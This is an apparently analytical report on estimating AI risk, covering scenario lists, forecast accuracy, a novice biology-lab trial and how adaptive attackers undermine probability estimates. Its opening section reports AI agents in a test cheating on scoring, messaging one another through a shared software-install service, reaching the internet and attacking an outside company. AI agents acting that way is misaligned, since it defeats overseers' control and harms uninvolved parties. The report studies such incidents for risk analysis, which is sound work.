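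| What happened | What earlier work had described |
|---|---|
| Agents cheated on their tasks | Researchers had documented AI systems exploiting flaws in scoring for about a decade |
| Agents got around technical limits | Touzet and colleagues warned that AI models can find ways around safety rules |
| A company lost control of agents that it was running internally | Mylius studied an untrusted agent inside an AI company and the ways it might send data outside |
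| More than a thousand separate agents formed a group | Not in any of the scenarios above |
| Agents attacked an uninvolved company to learn about a test | Not in any of the scenarios above |

Researchers had anticipated most of the elements, but these scenarios did not combine them. Carpenter and colleagues begin their paper with science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not the automobile. Cheating by a single agent was already familiar, but collaboration made it far more dangerous. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An analyst who estimated what one agent could do and multiplied by the number of agents would have missed the effect of collaboration.

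Isolating the agents should have protected against routes to harm that nobody had listed, as the bank's two-day hold would. It failed because the agents shared a service for installing software, which they used to leave messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's safeguard therefore relied on a wrong assumption about that service.

The incident also conflicts with the assumption in *Dark Speculation* that people do not forget an event once someone has observed it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders responding to a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the communication, so their list of risks omitted a problem that colleagues had already observed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed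 several warnings and failed to act on them.

### Scoring the lists

Researchers could test how well people anticipate AI harms by scoring published scenarios against later incidents. They would date each scenario, agree in advance on what counts as a match, and have independent judges make the comparison. These rules matter because a vague scenario matches almost anything. "An AI agent escapes from a test" would match the Hugging Face incident, but it would have given OpenAI little idea of what to fix.

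The score should also penalize scenarios that never happen, or a list could score higher just by being longer. It should account for how much harm each incident causes, because a list that anticipates 18 of 20 incidents is not much use if the other two cause most of the harm.

Fair scoring depends on reliable accounts of the incidents. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. A month later, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring system. A scenario about stealing answers would have seemed a close match in July but only a partial one in August. The later account is also provisional, since the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records.

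The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to cover which safeguards were in place, how the agents' reasoning developed and what role training played. The investigations could take weeks or months. They would let judges compare the causes of an incident and a scenario as well as their outcomes.

Analysts can also check whether a list is complete before anything goes wrong, by having two teams write lists separately. Suppose each team finds 20 routes, and 10 appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and their method gives a total of 20 × 20 / 10, or 40 routes. The teams have found 30 different routes between them, so about 10 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the same obscure routes. If two competent teams' lists hardly overlapped, a risk estimate based on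 either one would leave out many routes.

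## Are the estimated probabilities accurate?

Even with a complete list of routes to harm, the total will be wrong if the probabilities are wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection most strongly about human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number alone is not one. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

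### Past cases, theory and judgment

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident inductively, from the records of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Forecasters have tried several reference classes for extinction by AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgment, so forecasting AI extinction differs from car insurance only in degree, but they consider the difference very large.

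A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Using physics and data from nuclear tests, researchers can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technical progress and government decisions would combine to produce an AI catastrophe.

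The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgment. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. In their view, an estimate based on judgment still needs past cases or a theory behind it, and relying on judgment only lets the forecaster avoid explaining the estimate.

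If they are right, a likelihood estimate cannot replace a mechanistic model when there are no past cases, because only the mechanism could then justify the estimate. Apostolakis defines probability as a degree of belief, which explains what the 3% means but doesn't give anyone other than the estimator a reason to accept it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, partly because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied below the essay that the uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asked whether governments should check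 that the policies would help in that case too.

### Deciding without good numbers

The paper *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using probabilities even when they are rough. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after NASA launched it in 1986 despite engineers' warnings. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Because doing nothing is also a choice, a decision-maker has to use whatever probabilities are available, even if they are imprecise and contested. This is a good reply to anyone who refuses to estimate at all, but it gives no reason to trust any particular estimate.

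Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their title may suggest. They do not object to companies using forecasts in private decisions, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

Many estimates about misuse, like those about milestones, are easier to check than estimates about extinction. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. An estimate of how many ransomware attacks criminals will launch next year, or how many novices will succeed at a laboratory procedure, can be proved wrong early enough for a correction to be useful.

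### Shuttle flights and reactor-years

Older industries have had time to compare their estimates with events. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA's management the lower ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

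NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one per 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was right. Two losses are too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 50, but they effectively rule out the managers' figure.

One of the better estimates came from a reference class of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. A safety officer found that 121 of them had failed, about 1 in 24. He put the rate for mature rockets at 1 in 50, and thought that special care with parts and inspection might bring it to 1 in 100. AI developers have no similar record of past launches from which to estimate a failure rate.

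The accuracy of estimates for nuclear reactors is harder to judge. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt in each year of operation. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error.

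By the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, that would produce 0.7 core melts on average. How many there really were depends on what one counts:

| What the analyst counts | Cases | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at large commercial plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
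| Reactors with melted cores in those accidents, three of them at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The same, plus half a dozen partial melts at early or experimental power reactors | 11 | 1 in 1,300 |
| US commercial plants only, over about 3,600 reactor-years | 1 | 1 in 3,600 |

Counting each Fukushima reactor separately treats the core melts as independent, although one tsunami caused all three. Counting Chernobyl tests the study against a Soviet design, but the study covered only two American plants. The last row is therefore arguably the fairest test, though the single accident there is weak evidence. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000, American plants still had about a 16% chance of at least one core melt by 2011. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so even a perfect count of past accidents would not give today's rate.

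For the world as a whole, the estimate looks too low by a factor of 4 to 15. Reactor engineers had known components and thousands of reactor-years of experience, yet the record still doesn't settle how large the error is within that range.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, has since checked some of the shorter-term predictions. According to its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress.

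Experts also underestimated AI progress in a later survey. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the hard problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump may be less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that 33% was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three different ones between them.

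In the spring of 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, but *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that an early version of Claude Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

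Forecasters are sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. The Cybench error matters here because SaferAI's cyberattack models use Cybench scores as an input.

### Forecasts of help to novices

Benchmark scores do not directly measure harm. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect the two in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of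 virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

Nobody can check the 1.5% annual probability in a useful time, because the average wait for an epidemic at that rate would be 67 years. But an experiment can test one assumption behind the fivefold increase, which is that AI models that do well on such tests would also help people with lab work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals and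 a stocked laboratory but no protocols. The main outcome was success at three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. They had the most trouble with DNA assembly, where the models often produced wrong sequences.

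Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the main outcome before the results were in:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them are uncertain. The forecast of a 27% success rate for people with AI models was clearly wrong, since about 21 of the 77 would have finished at that rate and only four did.

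The trial is weaker evidence about the relative effect of AI. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues calculate that, with only nine successes in total, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial therefore does not prove that AI gives novices no help.

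The trial bears on Righetti's model of bioterrorism, in which another 10% of science and engineering graduates gain the laboratory ability for an attack. A rough calculation from the trial's counts puts the effect of AI between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7. A gain of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for novices with eight weeks and the AI models of mid-2025. However, Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, was describing a hypothetical result with future models, and his graduates may have more training and time.

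AI has advanced considerably since that summer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case for frontier models, and there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

The forecasters used the result sensibly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median rose to 0.7%. But their starting estimates were still guesses. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters were at or below 0.005% and another quarter at or above 1%, a 200-fold gap.

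So forecasters have tended to expect too little from AI on benchmarks and, in this one trial, too much from it in laboratory work. In a model that estimates harm from test scores, these errors push the estimate in opposite directions. They might cancel out, but an analyst has no reason to assume they will.

### One average, very different worlds

The gap between the average and the median in the fraud simulation becomes far larger when the inputs are more uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and an analyst considers 0.01, 0.10 and 0.90 equally likely as the chance of each. The average for a step is about 0.34, and multiplying three such averages gives a 3.8% chance of catastrophe. The 27 combinations behind that figure are spread out like this:

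| Chance of catastrophe | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 73% | 1 |
| 8% | 3 |
| 0.8% to 0.9% | 6 |
| 0.1% or less | 17 |

The median is 0.09%, and a single combination supplies about 70% of the 3.8% average. Someone who hears "3.8%" will probably imagine a moderate danger, but the analyst thinks the danger is most likely tiny, with a small chance that it is enormous.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applies this reasoning to catastrophe from out-of-control AI. His best estimate is 1.6%, and he argues that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He stresses that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude.

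Critics objected to Bates's use of a geometric mean to summarise his results. A geometric mean multiplies values together and takes a root, which gives small values much more influence. In the three-step example, the geometric mean of the 27 results is 0.09%, against 3.8% for the ordinary mean. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the ordinary mean implies 38,000 expected deaths and the geometric mean 900. The ordinary mean is the right one for deciding what prevention is worth, because expected deaths depend on it directly. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates defended a geometric mean as the default but agreed that there was a reasonable argument for the ordinary mean.

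Critics also pointed out that he varied the numbers but kept the structure of the model fixed. In the example, the analyst treats the three steps as unrelated. If one fact, such as how hard AI systems are to control, makes all three chances high or low together, only three combinations remain, and the average rises from 3.8% to 24%.

Bates advises funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and this advice holds whichever average one prefers. If researchers found that the first step in the example had a 0.90 chance, the average would rise to 10%, and if they found a 0.01 chance, it would fall to 0.1%. These findings would justify very different policies, and debating the 3.8% figure would not show which one is correct.

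Lohn would rather report ignorance separately than fold it into a single probability. He asks how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against one, and how much remains unknown. An expert who says 25% might have 25% certainty of catastrophe and 75% certainty of safety. Another might say 25% with only 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of safety and 99.6% ignorance, because her limited evidence is split in the same proportion. Policymakers should treat the two experts differently. Reporting all three figures would be more honest about what the second expert knows, but it would give policymakers very little to compare with a risk limit.

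### Testing the forecasters

Another way to decide whose numbers to trust is to look at how well people forecast other things. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk at TU Delft, developed a way to test experts before using their answers. He adds questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives a low value with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once. Three experts might do as follows:

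| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck. To find it, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

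where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers in each column and pᵢ is the share that should be there. She then looks up the result in a standard statistical table, the chi-squared distribution. Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody gains by giving uselessly wide ones. The product determines how much weight the expert gets, and those who score too low on calibration get none.

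Accuracy on test questions is a useful guide if the skill carries over to the real ones, which is hard to establish for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. She would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so her penalty when the event does not happen is only 0.0001. If the events have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably that she is the worse forecaster, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common measure.

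Those totals are so large because few of the events in the example are rare. A test limited to rare events needs far fewer events. If she gives each of 500 independent events a 1% chance and her forecasts are accurate, the probability that none of them happens is less than 1%. An insurer can run such a test on 500 comparable cases, but nobody can do so for the risk that AI destroys civilisation. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also think, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that forecasting tournaments fit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

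People who forecast the laboratory trial accurately may still disagree widely about the probability of a disaster. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results. Their median estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference.

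### What would settle the point

Analysts can test parts of a risk model even when they cannot test its overall estimate. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing a model's estimates with the results of randomised trials before adding those results to the model. Otherwise, the estimates would match the results because they were based on them.

The obvious next step is to repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with current AI models and enough people to get a clear answer. If 6.6% succeed without AI, researchers would need at least 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Longer trials or easier tasks would also help by raising the number of successes. After seeing the first result, forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If the real figure were 30%, these forecasts would be far too low,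 whereas the first ones were too high.

Analysts can compare predictions about cyberattacks with incident records, but Jackson and colleagues note that sources differ widely on how much damage an attack caused. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, analysts will also find it difficult to observe what those criminals would have achieved without it. Estimates of AI's effect may then have to come from experiments with recruited participants.

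If analysts published such estimates in advance, and the results fell inside their 90% ranges about nine times in ten, there would be good reason to trust similar estimates about misuse. That record would still be little evidence about the accuracy of extinction estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to those estimates until somebody has a theory of how extinction would happen that has passed its own tests.

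## Do the probabilities hold when attackers adapt?

The checks described so far work best when a risk stays the same after people act on an estimate of it. Estimating how often a reactor valve fails does not make it fail more often. But people who deliberately misuse AI can study the defences, choose another target or wait for a better moment. A probability that was accurate when an analyst estimated it can therefore become wrong once a company uses it to choose a safeguard.

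### Protecting the likelier target

Suppose a criminal group plans one theft from a company with offices in London and Leeds. Based on past thefts, an analyst estimates a 0.8 chance that the group will choose London and a 0.2 chance that it will choose Leeds. A theft at either office would cost the company $1 million. The company can afford to check payments at only one office, and the check would stop any theft there.

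If the chances are fixed, checking payments in London reduces the expected loss from $1 million to $200,000. But if the group learns about the check, it will steal from Leeds instead. The chance of a theft there rises from 0.2 to 1, so the expected loss is $1 million again.

The 0.8 may have been an excellent estimate of how often thieves chose London while neither office checked its payments. More records from that period would not have corrected the mistake, because checking payments in London gave thieves a new reason to choose Leeds.

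### The dispute over terrorism risk

American risk analysts argued over this problem for several years after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using an event tree that ran from a terrorist group's decision to attack, through its choice of target and agent, to the casualties. Experts supplied a probability for each choice, much as engineers do for the failure of a pump.

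DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised the work's mathematics, needless complexity and treatment of terrorists. Five members of the review committee summarised the criticisms in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Terrorists pick the agent and target they think will best achieve their aims, so the committee wanted analysts to work out the likely choice from those aims instead of asking experts how probable each choice was.

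Parnell and colleagues illustrate the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to attackers choosing the World Trade Center and to their using planes as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than the general point because the product is the probability of one detailed plot, not the risk of terrorism as a whole.

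In response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide. It also criticized the proposed alternatives for assuming that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, when even the US government, with a decade of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. DHS said a realistic model would need to include the consequences terrorists expect, and that it had no such data.

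The committee also objected that DHS's scaling, which made all the risks add up to 100, hid how large they were. DHS replied that officials wanted to know the relative risks. Relative risks are enough to rank the agents, but not to judge whether the total risk is tolerable.

DHS (2008) attached a poll of seven prominent risk experts, conducted by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. Five agreed that probabilistic analysis and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk, including John Garrick and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, whose work on defining risk and on levels of uncertainty is discussed earlier. The other two had reservations about relying on probabilities alone, but wanted to supplement them with other methods rather than replace them. The poll shows that some experts disagreed with the committee. It is not evidence that the 2006 assessment was sound, because the questions were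 about the methods in general and some of the seven may not have been familiar with the assessment.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns an earthquake or a terrorist. Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack under present defences, then estimate it again for each new defence. Their example was equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, which would deter some terrorists from using such missiles. They restated this argument in *Risk Analysis* in 2010 with three colleagues, including Steven Bennett, who had managed the assessment for DHS.

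This works for the simplest version of the problem. In the two-office example, the analyst can ask an expert how likely the group is to attack Leeds if London checks its payments. An expert who says "almost certain" has accounted for the group's move to Leeds without using game theory.

### What the attacker may find out

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied to the 2010 article. Gerald Brown had served on the review committee. Their target is a formula that the article recommended:

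risk = chance of attack × chance that an attack succeeds × consequence

Suppose attackers know the defender's estimates, and experts have ranked five possible attacks from most to least likely. One attacker avoids the top two because he expects strong defences against them, and the bottom two because he expects them to fail. He therefore always chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker has no idea what will work and chooses whichever attack the experts ranked first, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

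Keeping the estimates secret would prevent both problems, but not the next one. An attacker can choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for each. If the attacker knows only these percentages, he will choose B, and the defender should protect against B alone.

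But the attacker may be able to find out through research whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which works 30% of the time. Brown and Cox calculate that protecting against B alone would save 540,000 lives on average, and partial protection against both would save 576,000. The table gives the expected deaths in this case and in two others worked out from the same figures.

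| What the attacker can find out | Protect against B only | Protect partly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (he picks A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The experts' 30% and 60% are correct in every row, yet the best defence changes.

If the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. In this example, that defence is partial protection against both plans, because its worst result is 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. The defender has to list what the attacker might know, but doesn't have to estimate how likely each possibility is. The method can be too cautious. A defender who is 90% sure that the attacker can't find out anything more would do better, on average, to protect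 against B alone.

Ezell and Collins (2011), in a *Letter to the Editor*, objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have. Analysts cannot use the missing knowledge itself, but they can still assign probabilities to what an attacker might discover, as in the middle row of the table. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model this with decision trees or game trees, but they object to asking an expert for the final probability without first building such a tree.

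They also doubt that experts can supply that probability. They cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* for the claim that expert forecasts of political events and conflicts are slightly less useful than random guesses. That claim is too sweeping, since superforecasters in Tetlock's later tournaments did much better on such questions. But those forecasts were of public events, and publishing them could rarely change the outcome.

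### Models of the attacker's decision

The review committee proposed three alternatives to asking experts for the probability of each choice:

- In a decision model, the analyst represents the terrorists' moves and the government's moves as choices, and treats only matters such as the number of casualties as uncertain.
- In a three-stage model, the defender invests in visible protection, the attacker sees it and picks the most damaging response, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has bought.
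- In a game-theoretic model, each side chooses the best reply to the other, and the consequences vary at random.

This changes the advice for the two offices. Each morning, the company could secretly toss a coin to decide which office will check its payments. Even if the thieves know about the coin, they don't know how it landed, so they have a 50% chance of failing whichever office they choose. The expected loss is $500,000, half of what it is when they can see that only London is protected. This calculation doesn't use the estimates of 0.8 and 0.2.

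Instead of using those estimates, the game assumes that the thieves want money, know that a coin decides, cannot discover the result, have only these two targets, and are willing to change their plans. If they stole from London 80% of the time out of habit, checking London every day would cut the expected loss to $200,000, and the coin would be the worse policy.

Suppose the company doesn't know which kind of thieves it faces. If it checks London every day and the chance that they adapt is *a*, its expected loss is:

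*a* × $1 million + (1 − *a*) × $200,000

This is below the coin's $500,000 only if *a* is less than 0.375. So the company still needs a likelihood, but now it is the likelihood that attackers will respond to its defences. Records of what happened after earlier security changes would help it estimate that, but a longer list of past targets would not.

A model of the attacker's reasoning can also be wrong about his aims. DHS thought the committee's alternatives would amount to planning for the worst case, since they assume an attacker who maximises damage and knows how to do it. That pessimism may be acceptable for choosing where to put defences, but it would greatly overstate the expected harm if most attackers are impulsive, badly informed or easily discouraged.

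### When the same attackers succeed at every step

Differences between attackers can distort an estimate even when nobody changes plans. In the voice-clone fraud, chances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 for the three steps gave 10 successes in 1,000 attempts. Now suppose that half of the attempts come from skilled groups and half from unskilled ones:

| | Skilled | Unskilled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call reaches an employee who can pay | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
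| The employee believes the voice | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The payment goes out in time | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expected successes in 500 attempts | 29.16 | 0.04 | |

The three averages are unchanged, but the expected number of successes is about 29 instead of 10, and the expected loss is $1.46 million instead of $500,000. The groups that get through the first step are mostly the ones that are good at the next two, but multiplying the averages treats each step as if a new, randomly picked caller took over.

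The analyst can avoid the error by asking for the chance of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 reach an employee, and skilled groups make 90 of those calls. The chance that the employee believes the voice is (90 × 0.36 + 10 × 0.04) / 100, or about 0.33. Skilled groups make nearly all of the calls that employees believe, so the chance that a believed call leads to a payment is about 0.89. Multiplying 0.10 by these two figures gives about 0.029, or 29 successes per 1,000 attempts.

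The original example defined its probabilities this way, as do SaferAI's cyberattack models. It is easy to lose track of the definition when the numbers come from separate sources. If a study has all kinds of criminals test their voice clones on employees, it will find 0.20, but the correct figure for the model is 0.33.

An analyst who multiplied the averages would underestimate total fraud and also exaggerate how much AI adds to it. Suppose AI doubles all three chances for the unskilled groups and does nothing for the skilled ones. The averages rise to 0.11, 0.22 and 0.55, and multiplying them gives a 33% increase in fraud. The true increase is about 1%, because the unskilled groups' successes rise only from 0.04 to 0.32.

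Conditional probabilities give the right total only while the mix of attackers stays the same. If the skilled groups moved to another kind of crime, the remaining 500 attempts would produce almost no successes, and the 0.33 and 0.89 would no longer apply. Brown and Cox invent a set of records in which such a hidden mix reverses the advice:

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
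| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For both groups of attackers, type B is about twice as likely to succeed as type A. In the bottom row, type A looks four times as likely to succeed, because elite attackers have rarely tried type B. A defender who sees only that row would defend against type A. If the new defence drives everyone from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

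### Copulas and Markov chains

Touzet and colleagues, citing 2025 work by their co-author Elija Perrier, complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Among the tools they suggest adapting to AI is the copula, a function that links uncertain quantities without changing the range the analyst has given to each one. For two quantities X and Y, it is the function C in:

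P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(P(X ≤ x), P(Y ≤ y))

If X and Y are independent, C multiplies the two probabilities. Other copulas describe cases where high values of X tend to occur with high values of Y. In the earlier fraud simulation, the computer picked the three chances independently, and the expected loss averaged $500,000. If all three are always low, middle or high together, the average rises to about $790,000. A copula can represent either case or any degree of dependence in between.

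The choice of copula matters most for rare disasters. Suppose two quantities each have a 1% chance of being extremely high. If they are independent, both are extremely high 1 time in 10,000. Under the most familiar copula, which comes from the bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 raises this to about 13 times in 10,000. Other copulas with a similar overall correlation give even higher figures, and an analyst with no past disasters to study has little basis for choosing among them.

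A Markov chain represents dependence over time. The analyst lists the states that an attack can be in, and gives the chance of moving from each state to each of the others. This suits attackers who try again. Suppose a caller has reached an employee who can make payments. There is a 20% chance that the employee believes the voice, a 40% chance that the caller hangs up and reaches another such employee, and a 40% chance that he gives up. If p is the chance that someone eventually believes him, then:

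p = 0.20 + 0.40p

So p is one in three, not one in five. But in a Markov chain, the next move depends only on the present state. If the first employee warns the others, the second call is less likely to succeed, so the analyst has to add a state for a company on alert. Neither tool can reveal a dependence the analyst has not thought of.

### Profiling attackers before a test

To separate skilled attackers from unskilled ones, analysts first have to say what they mean by "skilled". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, objects that AI developers often leave such assumptions vague or unstated. His proposal, which he submitted for a master's degree in June 2026, describes attackers by six attributes, each with several tiers:

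- technical sophistication;
- prior knowledge of the field;
- organisational capacity;
- operational infrastructure;
- financial capacity;
- time horizon.

Developers would state the attacker profile before testing an AI model, as medical researchers publish their plan of analysis before a trial. Otherwise, two companies might both report that their models give attackers little help, even though one is considering a lone amateur and the other a well-funded team. Existing frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK organise what attackers have already done, whereas Zhang wants profiles that developers can write before anyone has misused the model.

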